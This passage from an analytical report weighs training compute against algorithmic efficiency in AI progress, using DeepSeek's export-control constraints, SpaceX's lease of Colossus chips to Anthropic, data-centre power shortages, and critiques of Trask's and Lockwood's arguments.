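If most large gains grow with scale, a developer can't fully separate spending on algorithms from spending on compute. A method like the transformer saves the most compute in large runs, so developers with small budgets gain less from it. The response published by Epoch AI adds that researchers may need large experiments to learn which methods work. It quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible, because researchers with few chips could reject a method that does poorly in a small test but would have done best in a large one.

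This finding supports increasing training compute, whether by adding chips or by raising MFU. Both allow larger runs and experiments, and so bring the same gains from scale. The finding mainly weakens the case for holding compute constant and relying on better algorithms alone.

Even that conclusion needs some caution. According to the response, models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than methods whose benefit grows with scale do.

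### Compute and the length of tasks

Another group of studies relates compute directly to what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat it as the result of training compute and algorithmic efficiency:

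growth in task length = elasticity × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

All growth rates are logarithmic, as in the earlier decomposition. The elasticity is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

A comparison of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave an elasticity of task length with respect to training compute of about 0.45. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in ability. At that elasticity, ten times the training compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 2.8 times as long. Doubling MFU makes them about 37% longer if the algorithms don't change, which is equivalent to about three months of the historical trend.

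The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and the gains seem to level off for the largest models. For Qwen, the researchers inferred task lengths from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

With this elasticity, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. If task length doubles every seven months, the formula requires compute to grow about 3.9-fold a year, so compute and algorithms contributed roughly equally. But the range for algorithms is wide, from about 2- to 40-fold a year.

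The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments. Under this assumption, the long-run growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of total R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of task length.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. If the levelling-off in the two model families is real, the delays are longer. For example, 50% reliability on week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

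The forecast excludes the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that progress speeds up without more compute. It also assumes that a slowdown in compute growth affects models immediately. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that compute growth would slow by around 2029, but that AI progress might not slow until two or three years later.

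### Why trends can't separate the causes

Compute, data and staff grew while algorithms improved, so a reader of a trend line can mistake gains from the other three for gains from compute. At OpenAI, total R&D compute and the length of tasks its models could complete grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so ten times as much compute came with tasks about ten times as long. Within one model family, the same increase in compute lengthened the tasks only 2.8 times, so something else must explain the remaining factor of about 3.5.

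Whitfill and colleagues attribute this remainder to better algorithms, and the better algorithms to more compute for experiments. But OpenAI's staff also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the additional researchers could have produced the same improvements. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their model, halving compute growth reduced growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small even though this version gives staff about two-thirds of the weight in research. However, this version assumes that hiring continues at the same pace when compute growth slows.

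Comparing developers doesn't remove the problem, because those with the most compute may also have the best methods and data. The response published by Epoch AI acknowledges that one of its author's earlier studies assumed that all developers had equally good software. A critique by Whitfill suggests that correcting this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, show how a change of method can alter the trend. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning improves results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, according to an early estimate. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so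 the better method came with more compute.

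## What happened when labs had too few chips or too many

When a developer's access to chips changes for reasons unrelated to its research, the results can indicate how much the chips mattered better than a trend line can. Economists call this a natural experiment. The US government has limited Chinese developers' access to chips since 2022, and in 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, rented a large share of its chips to a competitor. Neither case is a clean experiment, because other things changed at the same time.

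### Chinese developers under export controls

In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. NVIDIA designed the H800, which has slower links between chips, to comply with the rules, but the government banned it too a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money.

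DeepSeek was still short of chips in 2026. When it previewed its next model, V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for the large Pro version as for the small Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The shortage was in chips for serving customers, but a developer without enough of those has few to spare for training.

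According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3 needed some 16 months earlier. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew a little more than twofold a year, while training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. V4-Pro's training used about a fiftieth as much compute as that of xAI's Grok 4.

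Some of the methods in V4 reduce the number of operations. The model compresses earlier parts of a text before applying attention to them. After a million tokens of text, V4-Pro generates the next token with 27% of the operations that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, and uses 10% of the memory for the earlier text. DeepSeek also switched to an optimiser called Muon, which speeds up learning.

Other methods keep the chips busier. DeepSeek sorts the experts into small groups and starts calculating for one group as soon as its tokens arrive, while the tokens for the next group are still on their way. Communication then costs no extra time as long as:

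peak throughput ÷ link bandwidth ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes sent per token

For V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip with the H100's FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s would need links of about 322 gigabytes per second, and faster links would help little. This is especially useful to a developer whose chips have slow links. DeepSeek tested the method on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found that it ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without it. The speedup reached 1.96 times in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

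The export controls may have pushed DeepSeek towards these methods, but they can't be the only reason. Using fewer operations and keeping chips busier saves any developer money, and Meta adopted both mixture-of-experts models and FP8 training without being short of chips. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them on much larger clusters. Efficiency can therefore help a developer with few chips keep up, but it is unlikely to put that developer ahead for long.

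### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by three to six months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the overall gap at about eight months when it tested the model in April 2026. The estimates differ largely because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. The table compares V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine tests.

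| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (breaking into software) | 71% | 32% |

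V4-Pro came close on public tests but did much worse on the two tests that developers can't practise on. CAISI also combined all the results into one scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4-Pro would solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

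Other measures make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These percentages are hard to compare with a lag in months, because when the best models score nearly 100% on a test, a weaker model can be only a few points behind and still fail at much harder work.

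Even eight months is a short lag for such a large difference in compute. If training compute alone determined ability and grew fivefold a year, a developer with a fiftieth of the compute would be much further behind:

lag = 12 × ln(50) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 29 months

The calculation is rough, because Grok 4 was unusually large and American developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. But it suggests that something other than compute made up for much of the difference.

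Efficiency is one possible explanation, and another is that Chinese developers learned from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it was not the only explanation. As with DistilBERT, the compute used to train such a model does not include the compute used to train its teacher.

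DeepSeek's report also describes distillation, but from the company's own models. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to learn from all of them. This does not show where the rest of the training data came from.

Both of these supports weakened in late 2026, when a new rule from the US Commerce Department and a clampdown by American developers left Chinese companies with dire prospects (The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*). Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model takes the same amount of computing, this implies that foreign data centres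 supply at least half of what Moonshot uses. Moonshot has a reason to stress the harm, since it wants the rules to change.

Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would be a much larger lag than DeepSeek currently estimates, but about the same as CAISI's estimate. Tracking the lag on the same set of benchmarks over the next year will be a better test. Even if the lag grows, it won't show whether chips or access to American models mattered more, because both became scarcer at the same time.

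### Training on Huawei chips

Domestic chips could eventually ease the shortage. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, but DeepSeek did not say whether it also used NVIDIA chips. By the usual rule, training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter as much as V4-Pro. "Part" could mean most of that work or only a short final stage, so Huawei's statement shows that training on its chips is possible, but not that it is competitive.

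The best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training, according to the South China Morning Post, and Huawei's support for V4 was mainly for serving. Serving is easier to move to a new chip because the model is finished and the chips don't have to exchange gradients. A developer that moves its training has to rewrite and test far more software, and may get a lower MFU until that work is done.

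### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

SpaceX had more chips than it needed. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of the more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the agreement gave it more than 300 megawatts of new capacity within a month.

The deal soon grew. SpaceX's June prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it would pay up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and notes that either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but can't give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and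 March 2027 for another.

SpaceX also agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month (Fortune, 2026). The two deals covered 435,000 GPUs, and The Information had counted roughly 500,000 at xAI that spring. The fleet was still growing, so SpaceX rented out a smaller share of it than these figures suggest.

In a post quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Elon Musk explained the lease by saying that SpaceX had already moved training to Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus describes the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

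Ludlow (2026) reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that SpaceX had planned to train its largest models on three sites at once. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that there had been technical trouble. Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two sites, and its ageing network caused delays. It also mixes several generations of chips, while the others mostly have Blackwell. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

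The problem was more likely too little bandwidth between SpaceX's sites, or software that did not hide the delays well, than the distance alone. A signal travels ten miles through optical fibre in about 80 microseconds, whereas a training step on a large model often takes a second or more. Google also kept its chips busy when it trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre.

Mixing chips can cause a larger loss. Suppose half of a cluster's chips are H100s and half are Blackwell chips with 2.3 times the peak speed, and every chip gets the same amount of work. The Blackwell chips finish early and wait, so the cluster runs as if it had only H100s. If an H100's speed is 1, the cluster averages 1 per chip instead of a possible 1.65. The Blackwell chips alone would provide 1.15 per chip of the original cluster, so removing the H100s would make training 15% faster. Software can avoid this by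 giving the faster chips more work, but this makes it harder to divide memory and communication.

Money is another possible explanation, and SpaceX might have rented out the chips even if they had worked well. It was about to sell shares to the public, its AI business was losing money, and the lease gave it billions of dollars a year to show to investors. Musk was also reorganising xAI with staff from SpaceX, and a co-founder was leaving, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The newspaper took xAI's utilisation of 11% as a sign that it had more chips than it needed, but a low MFU can equally mean that busy chips were running slowly.

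### What the lease says about each company

SpaceX chose to sell the computing rather than use the chips itself, so the extra chips were worth less to it for its own models than the rent. It may still have been short of computing overall, since it kept the newer site and was training its next model, Grok 5, there, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Musk also said that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". But in the spring of 2026, SpaceX seems to have had more trouble getting more work out of its chips than obtaining them.

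Anthropic was short of hardware and had been restricting customers' use of its models, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes. On the day the SpaceX deal was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on paid plans and stopped lowering limits at busy times for individual subscribers. The new capacity was mainly for serving customers, so the deal is only indirect evidence about training.

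Anthropic's payment of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs comes to about $3,850 per GPU, or $5.30 an hour if they are available all the time. Denain and Wu had assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the Chinese developers' training in 2024 and 2025. At the earlier illustrative price of $40,000 for an installed H100, the rent would cover the price of the chip in about ten months, not counting electricity and staff, or about 17 months for a GB200 at 1.6 times the price. The comparison is loose because the lease includes power and networks and covers several kinds of chip, but Anthropic would not pay so much if it had enough chips.

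A mix of different chips is also more useful for serving than for training. Each group of GPUs can process its own customers' requests without waiting for the others, so slow links between buildings and older chips in some of them do little harm. Hardware that makes a poor training cluster for one company can be valuable to another that uses it for serving. GPU counts in news stories and forecasts don't capture this difference.

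SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". SpaceX had a reason to describe demand as strong, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract, but the later expansion of the deal supports its claim.

### Shortages that money does not solve quickly

A developer that can afford chips may still have to wait for someone to make them. Each GPU needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Few companies can make the memory or do the packaging, and a shortage at either stage delays the finished chip. Micron, one of the main memory makers, said in December 2025 that it had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would produce in 2026.

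The buyer then needs a building with enough power to run the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he was short of finished buildings with power, no longer of chips, and that he could end up with chips in storage. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that utilities were struggling to supply enough electricity for AI projects and that land, transformers, cooling equipment and high-end GPUs were also in short supply.

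Colossus 1 uses 300 megawatts to run about 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a site that got its last 100 megawatts late would have about 73,000 GPUs, worth $2.9 billion at $40,000 each, sitting idle until the power arrived.

Many developers no longer wait for the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas power that companies plan to build specifically for American data centres, in addition to about 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Developers won't build all of these, and the plants need turbines and permits of their own. But companies would have less reason to generate their own power if they could connect to the grid quickly.

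Anthropic's contracts show how long a company can wait for working chips after committing to pay for them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report that $213.8 billion of its planned spending either depends on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or can be cancelled. Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. In the meantime, it buys more expensive short-term computing, including $5.0 billion in a single quarter. A company in this position can use more money to get capacity sooner mainly by outbidding others for chips that already work.

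Chips in storage count as capital expenditure as soon as the company pays for them, but they never enter an MFU figure, because MFU is divided by the peak throughput of the chips in use. A fairer measure of what the money bought is:

useful share of purchased peak = share of purchased chips in service × MFU

If a developer buys 100,000 GPUs, has power for only 70,000 and runs those at 40% MFU, it will report 40% but use only 28% of the peak compute it bought. Better kernels would help only the 70,000 chips that have power. Ai2's measure of availability wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it covers only machines already in the cluster.

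Chips also lose value while they sit in storage. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a buyer who stores a chip for six months could have bought 22% more performance for the same money by ordering later. Companies still order early because they might otherwise get no chips. During a shortage, capital expenditure can therefore grow much faster than training compute without any fall in MFU.

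### What researchers say they are short of

In *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in companies and universities about what limits their work. More of them credited the success of their projects to talent than to large amounts of compute, and more said they would spend a bigger budget on hiring people than on compute.

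Academics in the survey did not seem to feel much more constrained by compute than researchers in industry, despite the common view that universities are short of it while companies have plenty. Respondents who already used the most compute tended to be the most worried about getting enough.

The survey predates most of the current spending on AI, and few respondents were training the largest models. Their answers may also understate how much compute matters, because researchers choose projects they can finish with the machines they have. An academic with eight GPUs may never propose an experiment that needs a thousand, and won't report a shortage on the project chosen instead. Dettmers's group at Ai2 similarly designed its coding model around 32 GPUs.

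Ai2's queue suggests otherwise, with requests for two or three times as many GPUs as the institute has. But researchers gave up nothing by requesting GPUs under its old scheduler, whereas Musser and colleagues asked people to choose between more compute and more staff. Almost anyone will request a GPU if they give up nothing for it, including some who would rather have another engineer. An institute could find out which shortage is worse by offering each team the same sum to spend on either GPU time or staff and seeing what it buys.

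## Whether money should move from data centres to efficiency

Some researchers think the AI industry spends too much on chips and too little on research. Andrew Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, suggests that $10 billion might be better spent on fundamental AI research than on data centres or the electricity grid. Lockwood argues more narrowly that developers no longer need the very largest training clusters.

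### The case that most AI computing is waste

Trask says the cost of language models falls about tenfold a year, and he attributes most of this to software. He reasons that if a new version of an algorithm does the same job at a tenth of the computing cost, roughly 90% of the old version's cost was waste. After another tenfold improvement, 99% of the original cost looks like waste. He expects much larger savings to come.

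GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used all its parameters for every token. Trask compares this to a librarian who reads the whole library before answering with a single word. A mixture-of-experts model is like a librarian who reads only one section, and Trask thinks future models could go straight to the right book or page. Developers also make models far larger than the stored information requires, because the spare capacity makes learning easier, and they retrain models from scratch to add new abilities. Trask would instead use a small "cognitive core" that handles language and reasoning and looks up facts elsewhere, so it would rarely need retraining.

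He multiplies the possible savings together:

lowest estimate: 4,000 × 10 × 7/2 = 140,000

highest estimate: 39,000,000 × 40 × 7/2 = 5.46 billion

The first number in each line is the saving from using fewer parameters per token, and the second is the saving from smaller models. The 7/2 comes from assuming that training takes five-sevenths of a leading developer's computing and would almost disappear, leaving two-sevenths.

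Nearly all of this is algorithmic efficiency, not utilisation. A developer at 20% MFU could gain at most a factor of five from full utilisation. Using fewer parameters per token, as mixture-of-experts models do, also tends to lower MFU.

### Whether Trask's multipliers hold up

The largest multiplier is based on counts of library books, not an experiment. Trask imagines a library with 50 sections and estimates that each holds between 1,933 books, if it is an ordinary American library, and 2.6 million, if it contains every book in the world. He assumes each book has 100 to 300 pages. Multiplying these ranges gives about 193,000 to 780 million, but he uses 4,000 to 39 million and does not explain the difference. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the multiplier from sections to books at only 100 to 10,000. He says that the estimate rests on intuition and that libraries can give only a rough order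 of magnitude.

These numbers are extreme when applied to a real model. A further 4,000-fold reduction in DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would leave about 9 million, less than a tenth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 has. A 39-million-fold reduction would leave about 950. Trask cites no experiment in which so few parameters produce useful text.

The multipliers also overlap. If a model already skips the parameters it doesn't need for a question, deleting unused parameters saves memory but few operations. A cognitive core that keeps facts outside the model avoids the same calculations in another way. Trask's 10- to 40-fold saving from smaller models also comes from techniques that he says make training more efficient, but his calculation applies it to serving, after he has already cut training to almost nothing.

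Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements and found that such gains don't simply multiply. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers' summary of that study, reports that most past gains also depended on scale. Holding back compute would therefore also hold back some of the efficiency gains Trask hopes for.

His tenfold yearly rate is more reasonable, but it describes the cost of using AI, which also reflects competition and cheaper hardware. For training, Ho and colleagues estimated only about a threefold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. That figure includes gains from later stages of training and measures how quickly developers catch up with abilities that other models already have. Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because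 of distillation.

If efficiency improved threefold a year, a 140,000-fold saving would take about 11 years and a 5.46-billion-fold saving about 20. At tenfold a year, they would take about five and ten years. Trask warns that a single software release could bring much of the saving at once, but the largest jump he cites is DeepSeek's, which he puts at 25- to 50-fold.

### What it costs to find a better method

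"Waste" fairly describes the debugging option that slowed NVIDIA's robotics cluster, because the team could have switched it off at any time. It is a less fair description of a method that everyone used because nobody had found a better one. Finding a better one takes research, and Trask's percentages leave out the cost of that research.

METR (2026) estimated this cost for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. By Trask's definition, the original program was 97% waste. But METR estimated that the speedup took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Two of the leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

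The original run used six GPU-hours, which cost $12 at $2 per GPU-hour. Even if the new version cost nothing to run, it would take more than 20,000 training runs for the savings to cover the cost of the work.

The contest was worthwhile because it produced methods that were useful elsewhere, such as the Muon optimiser, which DeepSeek used to train V4. Finding a method costs the same however many runs later use it, so the developers with the largest computing budgets gain the most from research. This is a better argument for Trask's proposal than calling the old methods wasteful.

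However, cheap improvements run out. The early NanoGPT records cost only about $200 of labour per 1% gain, mostly because contributors borrowed known techniques. Later records cost about $2,500 per 1%, and METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed one. METR (2026) also warned in an earlier post that training such a small model probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion parameters.

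### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

Lockwood's evidence comes from running large systems. He designed AI training clusters at Microsoft and supported the training of a very large model there. He now works at VAST Data, which sells storage for AI clusters. He presented his argument in a short talk at a supercomputing conference in spring 2026, and describes it as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion.

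His main example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew within five months. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model at the time. He reasons that if the profit margins were similar and GPT-4o ran on a single eight-GPU server, one copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs. Training at that scale was also difficult because the GPUs and network equipment were new. Specialists had to deal with unfamiliar faults around the clock, and the company paid for the chips whether they worked or not.

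OpenAI's first reasoning model, released a few months earlier, was received much better. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster. His reasons are that the two models came out close together, Microsoft had mentioned only one giant machine, and OpenAI never released a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train. This evidence is weak. Training a model to reason also starts from a model that has already been through the main training stage, so a fair comparison would include the compute used in that stage. Reinforcement learning itself has since come to require a lot of compute. Reflection used more than twice as many GPU-hours for it as for Beam's main training stage.

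Lockwood also looked at data from a couple of dozen production training runs. Most of the developers behind them seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days to training huge ones for months. He does not name the developers, and he used whatever runs he had data on, so the sample may not include any of the leading companies.

Another reason to own many chips is that they shorten training runs. In Lockwood's example, a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000, so the developer finds out much sooner if the design has failed. Lockwood treats the cost as the same either way, but in CoreWeave's tests, using four times as many chips raised the GPU-hours by 46%.

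Lockwood thinks companies keep building giant clusters mostly because of sunk cost. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for Fairwater, a 450-megawatt design for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, in 2023, just after GPT-4 had made scale look like the safest way to progress. Sunk cost may explain why Microsoft finished the building, but it does not explain why Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans between January and October 2026. Much of that money pays for serving customers, however, so the increases are weak evidence about training.

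The models of 2026 weaken Lockwood's claim that bigger models aren't worth the trouble. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. That is twice the price of Anthropic's Opus model, so by Lockwood's reasoning Fable 5 should need about twice as much hardware. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi quotes a user who says the model has a "big model smell". These are only hints, because Anthropic has not published the model's size. But Anthropic released another model of the same class in September, according to its *System Card* (2026), whereas OpenAI gave up on GPT-4.5.

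SpaceX's trouble training across three sites supports Lockwood's view better. A larger model may be worth building even if the largest possible cluster is not the best place to train it.

### Dividing a budget between chips and efficiency

A simple model shows how much money should move. Suppose a developer spends K on chips and L on efficiency work, and its utilisation u depends on L:

useful compute ∝ K × u(L)

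Moving one dollar from chips to efficiency work costs the developer a fraction 1/K of its chips. It raises utilisation by a fraction u′(L)/u(L), where u′(L) is the increase from one more dollar. The best split is where the loss and the gain are equal:

u′(L) ÷ u(L) = 1 ÷ K

With a chip budget K of $10 billion, moving $100 million (1%) to efficiency work pays off if it raises utilisation by slightly more than 1% in relative terms, for example from 40% to a little over 40.4%.

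The best amount to move depends on how quickly the returns on efficiency spending diminish. Under the table's assumptions, utilisation starts at 20% and can't exceed 45%, and each $100 million spent on efficiency closes 63% of the remaining gap.

| Spending on chips | Best spending on efficiency | Share of chip spending | Utilisation reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10.5 million | 10.5% | 22.5% |
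| $1 billion | $181 million | 18% | 41% |
| $10 billion | $403 million | 4% | 44.6% |

In this example, the small developer should leave most of its capacity unused, because raising utilisation would cost more than buying extra chips. The largest developer should spend the most on efficiency, but only a small share of its budget, because utilisation has a ceiling. The example's numbers are invented, but any ceiling would make efficiency spending a small share of a large enough budget. Large developers can justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars to use their chips better, but they can't justify halving their chip budgets.

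Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling, which makes the case for research stronger than the case for tuning. Trask's $10 billion is about 1.4% of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest in 2026. If all four could use the results, the research would pay for itself by making their computing about 1.4% more efficient, without any of his enormous multipliers. A company with a $200 billion budget would need a gain of about 5% to justify funding the research by itself. However, these companies already fund a lot of research, and another $10 billion may achieve less than the same amount did before.

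The calculation changes when a developer can't buy more chips. Money for engineers then takes nothing away from the chip budget, so the developer should compare it with what extra computing is worth. If it would willingly pay λ times the normal price for more chips, the best level of efficiency spending satisfies:

u′(L) ÷ u(L) = 1 ÷ (λ × K)

Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly 1.8 to 3.5 times as much per GPU-hour as Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers. That suggests a λ in the same range, although the prices cover different chips and services. For a developer with $10 billion of chips, $100 million of efficiency work would then recover its cost if it raised utilisation by only 0.3–0.6%.

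### Why developers still put most of their money into chips

A developer might accept waste to finish sooner. Trask writes that a company in a race will train a model in three months for $100 million rather than in eight months for $10 million. The extra $90 million is worth paying if releasing the model five months earlier brings in more than $18 million a month. The lead may also attract researchers, investors and customers who can easily switch to whichever model is best.

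The need for speed is less of an obstacle to ordinary tuning, because engineers can often work on the software while the model is training, as ByteDance's did. A 10% rise in throughput shortens a 90-day run by about eight days, so delaying the start by two weeks to get it would be a mistake. The race mainly discourages research that would hold up this year's model, even if it might produce a better method next year.

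Skilled people are also scarce, and a larger budget can't quickly produce more of them. According to METR, ten of the 38 contributors to the NanoGPT contest produced 90% of the speed-up. One contributor it interviewed said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. If companies compete for the same few people, much of the additional money will go into higher salaries.

Testing can cost more than labour. Each 1% gain in efficiency on NanoGPT cost $2,500, while a 1% gain is worth $100 million to a developer with $10 billion of chips. METR notes, however, that researchers may need millions of dollars of computing to learn whether a method works on a leading model. If each test costs $5 million and one idea in 20 succeeds, each success costs an average of $100 million in tests alone. Cheap experiments on small models can weed out many failures, but some ideas work only at small scale. A large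 part of any research budget will therefore go back into chips, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

Efficiency gains also make additional chips more attractive. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives two reasons. A better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes the run a better investment. Cheaper AI can also replace human labour in more kinds of work, which increases demand for the chips used to serve customers. Some gains do less to encourage large runs. Distillation, for example, mostly helps developers match what others have already achieved.

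Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This counts against Trask's prediction that better software could suddenly destroy demand for GPUs, though it does not prove that efficiency caused the increase. OpenAI's total computing capacity at least tripled in 2025, even though the company used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Trask takes as a sign of such a drop in demand.

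People often call this effect the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI warns against treating it as a law. More efficient cars have mostly reduced fuel use, while greater efficiency has often increased water use. The price of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000, but then shrank relative to the economy as markets became saturated. AI spending could also grow and eventually shrink relative to the economy if people stop finding new uses for models.

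Efficiency work can still be worthwhile when developers reinvest the savings. A developer that spends its savings on a larger training run gets a better model instead of a smaller bill, and it may prefer that. Because of this reinvestment, better efficiency is unlikely to make data centres unnecessary while demand keeps growing.

Rivals can also copy an efficiency gain, as DeepSeek's published methods allow, whereas a developer has sole use of its chips. The original developer then keeps its savings but loses its competitive lead. A single company therefore has less reason than the industry as a whole to pay for a widely useful discovery, which strengthens the case for public funding of the research Trask wants.

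### AI systems that write GPU code and tune training

AI agents could make efficiency work much cheaper and ease the shortage of specialists. Reported gains range from about 1% to 52-fold, depending largely on how good the original code was.

The largest figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up about threefold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so the original program is easy to speed up. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* also points out that Anthropic's test uses CPUs, which makes it a poor guide to training on thousands of GPUs.

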